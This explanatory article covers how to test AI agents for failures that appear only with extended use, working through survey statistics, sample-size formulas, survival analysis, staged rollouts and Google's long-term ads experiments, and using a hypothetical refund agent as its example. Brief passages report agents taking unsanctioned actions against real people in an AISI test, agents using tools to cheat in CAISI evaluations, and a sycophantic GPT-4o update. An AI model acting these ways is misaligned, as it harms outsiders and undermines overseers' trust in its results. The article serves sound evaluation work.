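The best-known figure about pilots comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA, which stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The report drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

The 95% applies to specialised tools built into a company's work. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The 5% is a share of all the organisations, including those that never ran a pilot. Of those that ran one, 25% succeeded. For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, which is 80% of those that ran one.

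A tool counted as successful if users or executives said it had brought a marked and lasting gain in productivity or profit. This standard relies on people's impressions instead of company accounts, and it is demanding. A tool that saved everyone a little time could fail it, as could a useful tool whose benefits nobody had measured. Finding no measured return is therefore much weaker than finding that there was no return. The sample was also small and not random, so even the 25% figure is only a rough guide.

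The research firm Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its own AI proofs of concept had never reached widespread use, Lorica reports. This figure looks similar to the previous company's but means something different, because a proof of concept is often a cheap way to find out whether an idea is worth pursuing. A company that tries 25 ideas and adopts the best three will also have an 88% failure rate, and may be very happy with the result.

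### Are companies losing confidence in agents?

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports results from surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, the share who said they already let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

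A fall of 19 points in one month is suspiciously large. The two surveys used different groups of volunteers. The August group had 140 people, and more of them had the final say on AI purchases. The share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so the difference in their numbers doesn't explain the drop. Other differences between the groups might explain it, and the survey can't show what caused any real change of mind.

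In the survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers during the previous year. This confirms that passing a test doesn't guarantee reliability, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the result also depends on how much each organisation released. If 5% of releases that pass the tests later fail, an organisation with 20 releases a year has a 64% chance of at least one failure.

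### Which results become public?

Apart from the sepsis studies, the cases above are public largely because someone had a reason to publicise them. Klarna was reportedly considering a stock market listing when it announced its first-month results. *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, from Klarna's investor Sequoia Capital, repeated the figure of 700 in a podcast title. The Australian union was defending jobs, and a bank apologising to its staff is more newsworthy than a bank whose bot works tolerably well.

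PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes an adviser who once needed ten minutes and about 15 screens to issue a discount code and now types a prompt. The saving may well be real, but Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. Both are likely to choose their best cases, so the winner's curse applies to these reported successes too.

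Suppose 100 companies adopt the same tool. Seventy get a modest benefit, ten do extremely well and 20 give up. If the vendor publicises the ten and newspapers cover three of the 20, the public will see ten successes, three failures and none of the 70 modest results. Collecting more press reports won't fill in the other 87. A buyer would learn more by asking the vendor how many customers who started a year ago still use the tool, then calling a few that left.

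## How can a test catch failures that appear only with extended use?

A short trial misses a failure when it leaves out the cause, such as an unusual request, months of accumulated notes or an employee who has stopped checking. A longer trial helps only if these causes can take effect during it and testers can tell from the results which one led to a failure.

A hypothetical company handles customer service for 1,000 online shops, each with about 20 refund requests a week. It wants an agent to look up each order, apply the shop's policy, pay or decline the refund and reply to the customer. The agent keeps notes on each shop and reads them before the next request. Staff can overrule its decisions. The company could test the agent in six stages, each adding new conditions.

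The company has to define success before anyone sees a result. Here, a request succeeds if the right customer gets the right amount, no other record changes and the reply is accurate. A failure is serious if it costs a shop or customer more than $100.

### Random cases from real work

The company draws 400 requests at random from the past year, because a demonstration or a set of cases that staff remember would probably contain too few awkward ones. It gives each request to a fresh copy of the agent. If the agent handles 372 of the 400 correctly, its success rate is 93%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 90% to 95%.

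A random sample will contain few of the requests where mistakes cost most. If 1% of refunds exceed $500, only about four of the 400 will. The company can draw another 100 refunds over $500 and weight the results by how common each kind is. An agent that succeeds on 94% of ordinary requests and 70% of large ones has an overall success rate of $0.99\times94\%+0.01\times70\%$, or 93.8%. That average doesn't show that the agent gets 30% of large refunds wrong.

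The agent should work on a copy of the records, with no access to real payments. In 2026 AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, disclosed that agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Testers need to read some transcripts as well as check the final records, because CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, has found that agents can use their tools to cheat. The agent's computing limit should match the one it will have in daily use, since AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit changes how capable agents appear.

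### Repeated runs and reworded requests

Running each request once can't show whether the agent always fails on the same 7% of requests or occasionally fails on any request. The company therefore runs each request five times as the customer wrote it, then five times reworded, with typos, an angry tone or a missing order number. Rabanser and colleagues score repetition and rewording separately, and the company should too. An agent that succeeds in all five original runs but only two of the reworded ones has trouble with changes in wording.

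Reruns are a poor way to estimate the average success rate more precisely. With $n$ requests and $k$ runs of each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{B+W/k}{n},$$

where $B$ is the variance between requests, because some are harder, and $W$ is the variance between runs of the same request. If $B$ is 0.04 and $W$ is 0.025, running 400 requests once gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Running each of them five times reduces it only to 1.1 points, while running 2,000 different requests once reduces it to 0.6.

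Testers can stop rerunning requests once their results are clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that does this and keeps running only the tasks whose results are still uncertain. In an evaluation of 200 tasks with ten planned runs each, optstop cut between 57% and 97% of the runs, according to the accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*. The company should require very precise results before it stops testing large refunds, because a few successes in a row are weak evidence against a 2% failure rate.

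### Long sessions that carry the agent's work forward

So far, every run has started with empty notes. Next, the company has the agent work through 1,000 past requests from one shop, about a year's worth, in their original order while keeping its own notes. At the start and after every 250 requests, testers pause the agent and give a copy the same 40 check cases. The original never receives these cases, so they can't affect its notes.

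Suppose the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 halfway through the year. An agent with fresh instructions would apply the new rule, but one with old notes may keep applying the 30-day rule. Testing each request separately would not reveal this error. The company should repeat the year-long test with several dozen shops, because the results from one may not hold for others.

Zhu and colleagues, whose benchmark tested agents' memory over 50 sessions, also devised a way to identify why an agent answered wrongly. They first replaced the agent's search of its notes with a perfect one, then gave the agent the relevant passages from the original history. If perfect search corrects the answer, the agent had the fact but couldn't find it. If only the original passages help, the fact was missing from the notes or garbled in them. If neither helps, the model is misusing information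 it has been given.

They also tested what happens when a provider replaces the model, by switching models at session 30 in one run but not in a paired run. After a switch from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the newer Haiku 5.5, a memory that the model keeps rewriting lost an extra 64% of the stored facts. Memories that keep and search the original text lost none. The refund company could run the same paired test before every upgrade.

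### A field trial with real customers and staff

Tests on old requests can't show how people will adapt to the agent. Customers may learn that mentioning a lawyer gets them a refund, and staff may stop reading the agent's decisions after a good month. To detect such changes, the company runs a three-month field trial with 100 shops. Half of them, chosen at random, use the agent, and the others continue with human staff alone.

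The company assigns whole shops, rather than single requests, to each group because the agent's notes and the staff's habits carry over from one request to the next. It has people check a random sample of refunds from both groups. It also counts repeat complaints, staff time (including time spent on corrections) and disputes in which customers ask their bank to reverse a payment. A dispute may arrive weeks after the refund, so the company has to keep tracking each request after the agent closes it.

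Satisfaction ratings are not enough to catch failures that appear only with extended use. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well in an A/B test because people liked its answers on first reading.

### What official field tests cover

Government programmes have begun to test AI with people, but few of the tests last long. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The applications had to plan meals, plan travel or discuss a television series without giving away the plot. NIST tested them with scripted prompts, with people trying to make them break their rules, and with people using them normally.

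Scripted prompts and normal use gave quite different results. The full NIST (2025) report gives example risk scores on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. One television application scored 2.3 with scripted prompts and 4.3 in the field test, while a meal planner scored 6.3 with scripted prompts and 2.8 in the field test. The conversations were also difficult to judge. In 111 of 741 cases from early assessments, annotators could not decide whether an application had broken a rule.

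Each session paired one tester with one application. Testers chatted until they felt they had what they needed, then rated how likely they were to use the application again. That rating is a first impression and can't show whether they would still want the application after a month. NIST's glossary describes the conditions as "pseudo-real world". In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

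British tests have also mostly used set tasks. In February 2026, AISI reported a pilot trial of AI on simulated office work. It also commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial in which half of the 157 participants had AI for a series of cybersecurity challenges. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* acknowledges that tasks in experiments are often more clearly specified than those in real workplaces.

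*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of AI help for beginners, came closer to testing sustained use. It followed 153 people through 39 laboratory sessions over eight weeks and recorded their chats and progress throughout. All of them were trained to use language models before being randomly assigned to groups, so early inexperience with the tool should have mattered less.

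### How many cases does it take to detect a decline?

If the refund agent's true success rate falls from 95% to 90%, its failures double. Detecting this takes more cases than most people would guess. To compare two periods with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, whose average is $\bar p$, the company needs

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

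cases in each period. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

| Fall in success rate | Independent cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 141 |
| 95% to 90% | 435 |
| 95% to 93% | 2,213 |

These numbers assume that each case is a separate piece of evidence. Ten requests from one shop share the same policy, staff and notes, so if the agent has misunderstood the policy, it may get all ten wrong for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of cases by

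$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of cases from each shop and $\rho$ is how strongly their results correlate. With ten cases per shop and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and the company needs 827 cases instead of 435. The same applies to several requests from one customer or one long session. It is therefore better to check two cases from each of 200 shops than 40 from each of ten.

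Trials with people are often too small to detect modest changes. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials comparing people with and without AI for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. The median trial had 110 participants. A trial of that size, with 55 people in each group and one pass-or-fail task per person, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raises the success rate from 50% to at least about 76%.

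### How long until the first serious failure?

An average success rate doesn't show when failures happen. The company can instead measure how long each shop goes before its first serious failure, but some shops will leave before they have one. The company would underestimate the agent's risk of failure if it counted those shops as permanent successes, and overestimate it if it dropped them.

The usual solution is to count each shop only for as long as the company can observe it. For example, suppose 100 shops start using the agent. Ten have a serious failure in the first month, and 20 others leave at the end of it. In the second month, seven of the remaining 70 have their first serious failure, and 23 others leave. In the third month, four of the remaining 40 have their first serious failure.

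The risk of a serious failure was 10% in each month, so the chance of getting through all three months without one is $0.9\times0.9\times0.9$, or 73%, and the chance of at least one is 27%. Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier method. Treating the shops that left as successes would lower the failure estimate to 21%, and ignoring them would raise it to 37%.

The 27% estimate assumes that shops that leave would have faced the same risk as those that stay. If they leave because they see signs of a coming failure, the estimate is too low, so the company should ask them why they left. It can also calculate the lower and upper bounds. The three-month figure is 21% if none of the 43 shops that left would have had a serious failure, and 64% if all of them would have.

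Monthly risks also help distinguish compounding from degradation. If the risk stays at 10% a month, the share of shops that have had a failure grows over time, but the agent is no worse. If the risk rises to 15% and then 20%, something is deteriorating. A falling risk is harder to interpret, because the agent may not have improved. Suppose half the shops face a constant 20% monthly risk and the other half 2%. The high-risk shops have their first failures early, so the average risk among the rest falls from 11% in the first month to under 4% in the twelfth.

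### Staged release with rules for stopping

In three months, the 50 shops with the agent would send it about 13,000 requests. A fault that affects one request in 20,000 has about an even chance of not appearing in that time, but would appear about once a week across all 1,000 shops. Full use also brings simultaneous requests and less willing users, which pilots leave out. The company therefore adds shops in groups and decides beforehand what would make it stop adding them.

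A company could pause its rollout if there are at least two serious failures in the first 500 requests after an expansion. If the true rate of serious failures is an acceptable 0.1%, it will pause unnecessarily 9% of the time. If the rate is 1%, it will pause 96% of the time. Each stage also has to last long enough for late disputes to arrive, or the company will expand before it knows about them.

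Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Someone who tests for a decline five times as the data build up, using the usual 5% threshold each time, has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold of about 1.6% for each test keeps the overall chance at 5%. The company can react to a disastrous failure without waiting for a statistical test. If the agent pays every customer twice, that one incident is reason enough to stop the release while someone finds out why.

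### Did the agent, the users or the season change?

If staff rate the agent lower and customers complain more after six months, the company can find out whether the system has changed by rerunning a fixed set of tasks every month. Because it compares the same tasks each time, it may need fewer than 435 tasks. If 7% of tasks go from success to failure and 2% go from failure to success, about 280 tasks give 80% power to detect the five-point fall. If 5% go from success to failure and none go from failure to success, about 155 are enough.

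The fixed set should include long sessions as well as single requests. The bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning in spring 2026 affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a set of quick tasks would have missed it. The company also has to keep the tasks private so they don't end up in a model's training data. Because the work changes, it has to draw a fresh sample now and then.

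If the score on the fixed set stays steady, the users or the season could still be the cause. The company can separate these two by letting shops join at different times. The table shows made-up satisfaction ratings out of 7.

| What happened | Shops joined in | January | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty wore off | January | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | March | – | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
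| | May | – | – | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Something changed in May | January | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | March | – | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | May | – | – | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The company can identify the cause from the shops that join in May, because they start at 6.0 only if the cause is novelty. It couldn't do this with the January group alone, because it would see a fall in either case.

This works best if the company chooses the joining dates at random. If the most eager shops join first, later groups may give lower ratings simply because they are less eager. Randomizing the order adds little work, since few companies give a new product to everyone at once. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called such phased launches a big opportunity for experiments.

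A lasting comparison group also shows whether the early benefits persist. The company could keep 50 randomly chosen shops without the agent for a year. Suppose a refund takes four minutes of staff time with the agent in its first month and nine minutes without it. During the Christmas rush, the times rise to eight and 13 minutes. The agent still saves five minutes per refund, but someone who looked only at the shops using it would think that most of the benefit had gone.

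### How Google measured changes in users' habits

A comparison group shows a product's total effect, which combines what the product does today with what its users have learned from months of using it. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the two to find out whether poor advertisements in its search results taught people to ignore advertisements in general.

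In an ordinary A/B test, group A sees the usual advertisements and group B sees, for example, more of them. Clicks differ both because the advertisements differ and because group B's habits gradually change. The direct effect of the advertisements varies with the season and with other updates, often by more than the effect of the changed habits, and the team found it practically impossible to correct for this variation with statistics.

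Before the test, both groups saw version A, which confirmed that they behaved alike. Group B then saw version B, typically for about three months. Afterwards, both groups saw the same version again, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what group B had learned.

This gave no answer until the test was over, so the team added another group. Every day, they drew new users at random from a large pool that otherwise saw version A, and showed them version B for that day only. Let $D_t$ be the direct effect of version B on day $t$ and $L_t$ the effect of changed habits. Compared with version A, the long-term group shows $D_t+L_t$ and the one-day group shows only $D_t$. Subtracting gives

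$$(D_t+L_t)-D_t=L_t.$$

Both groups see the same version on the same day, so the season and other updates cancel out.

Users' habits changed quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly following $L_t=L_\infty(1-e^{-\lambda t})$, where $L_\infty$ is the eventual change. If half of that change takes 30 days, a two-week test will detect only 28% of it. Google used such results to cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years, which the team reports was good for both users and the business.

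Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, also built a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, mainly of ad quality. A company could build a similar model for AI once it had completed enough long trials to know which early signs matter. Google's model had few data points because each one required a study of several months, and the model did not cover changes to page design.

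The refund company could use Google's method to find out whether experience makes staff less careful. Each day, it would give the agent to a few randomly chosen shops from the comparison group, insert some wrong decisions, and correct them before any money moved. If those shops catch 60% of the errors and shops with months of experience catch 30%, the experienced staff have become less careful, provided the agents in both groups have equivalent notes. An agent in a one-day shop starts with no notes, so without this adjustment the comparison would mix changes in the staff with changes in the agent's memory.

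Google assigned cookies, the small files that identify a browser, to groups instead of assigning people. Coey and Bailey, researchers at Facebook, point out that one person may have several cookies and so be partly in both groups. Shops have stable accounts, which avoids this problem, but it would return if an employee moved from one shop to another.

### Monitoring after release

A finished trial can't detect failures caused by a later model update or a new kind of fraud, so the company keeps checking a random sample of refunds, rerunning its fixed tasks and recording serious failures. Complaints help reveal new kinds of failure but are a poor measure of how common those failures are. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops that included about 200 outside experts. One participant warned that most people ignore pop-up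 surveys unless they are unhappy.

The experts also described a lack of agreed standards, baselines and correct answers to compare outputs with. The refund company has baselines from its earlier stages if it kept the records. It can get correct answers by having people check some refunds, and software can help extend these checks to more refunds.

Suppose another AI model checks 5,000 refunds and approves 97% of them. People check a random 300 of the 5,000 and find that the model wrongly approved 4% and never wrongly rejected one, so the corrected success rate is 93%. Combining the model's checks with the human ones gives about as much precision as 490 human checks alone. People have to keep checking random samples, because the checking model can change too.

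Governments have started to include the period after release in their own testing. CAISI's 2026 agreements with leading AI developers cover assessment both before and after release.

### What makes long trials difficult?

At six minutes a case, 435 human checks take 43.5 hours for each period. If ten cases come from each shop, the company needs 827 checks, which take almost 83 hours. It can reduce this time by checking large refunds more often than small ones and weighting the results, as it did with its original sample.

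The model may also change before the trial ends. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests while keeping the same name, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches every shop with the agent on the same day, comparing them with shops that don't have the agent is still fair, but the comparison measures a changing service instead of one model. That may be what the refund company needs to know, since the service will keep being updated after the trial anyway.

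A provider can solve this problem by guaranteeing a dated version for the length of the trial, but the results may then describe a model that nobody still uses. The biology trial tested mid-2025 models, and its results came out in 2026. When a new model arrives, the refund company can repeat the automated stages within days, then give the new model to a random half of the shops that already use the agent. The company's earlier findings about how staff check decisions and how long disputes take to arrive may still apply to the new model, even if the old model's success rate does not.

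Simulated customers are cheap and can argue with an agent for thousands of sessions, but they may be more patient or honest than real ones. The company can test the simulation by giving it the same mix of requests as the field trial and comparing the failures. If real customers cause failures that simulated ones don't, success in the simulation is no evidence that the agent can handle real customers.

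Long trials also need more personal data, because the company has to link requests from the same customers over months. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of activity can identify someone even without a name. The company can replace names with codes and delete messages after grading them, but once the messages are gone, it can't recheck old cases when it discovers a new kind of failure. Approval can also be slow. A workshop participant said that even studies exempt from the usual human-subjects rules can wait months for permission.

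Some people refuse to join a comparison group, as METR found when developers declined to work without AI. They may accept a random waiting list more readily, because everyone on it eventually gets the agent. Others join the comparison group and use AI anyway. Paskov and colleagues report several remedies, including restricted laptops and an amnesty at the end for participants who admit to breaking the rules.

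If 20% of the comparison group secretly uses equally good AI, a true saving of ten minutes will look like eight. Removing those people from the data could introduce a new bias, since they may be the ones who benefit most. It is safer to compare the groups as originally assigned and divide the difference by the 80-percentage-point gap in AI use, which recovers the ten minutes if everyone benefits about equally.

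### What can a short test still settle?

A short test can show that an agent can do a task, and it can rule out a bad agent. Suppose a company requires 95% success and an agent fails five of 20 randomly chosen requests. An agent that met the standard would have only a 0.3% chance of doing so badly. The company doesn't need to run a three-month trial after that result unless someone fixes the agent first.

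An afternoon of paired runs can show that an update has broken a common kind of request. The right test can also quickly reveal some failures that take months to appear in daily use. The agent's notes depend on how much work it has done, not how many days have passed, so the company can put a year of one shop's requests through it overnight. But an overnight test can't show staff becoming complacent, or customers calling the bank about missing refunds, which may take them weeks.
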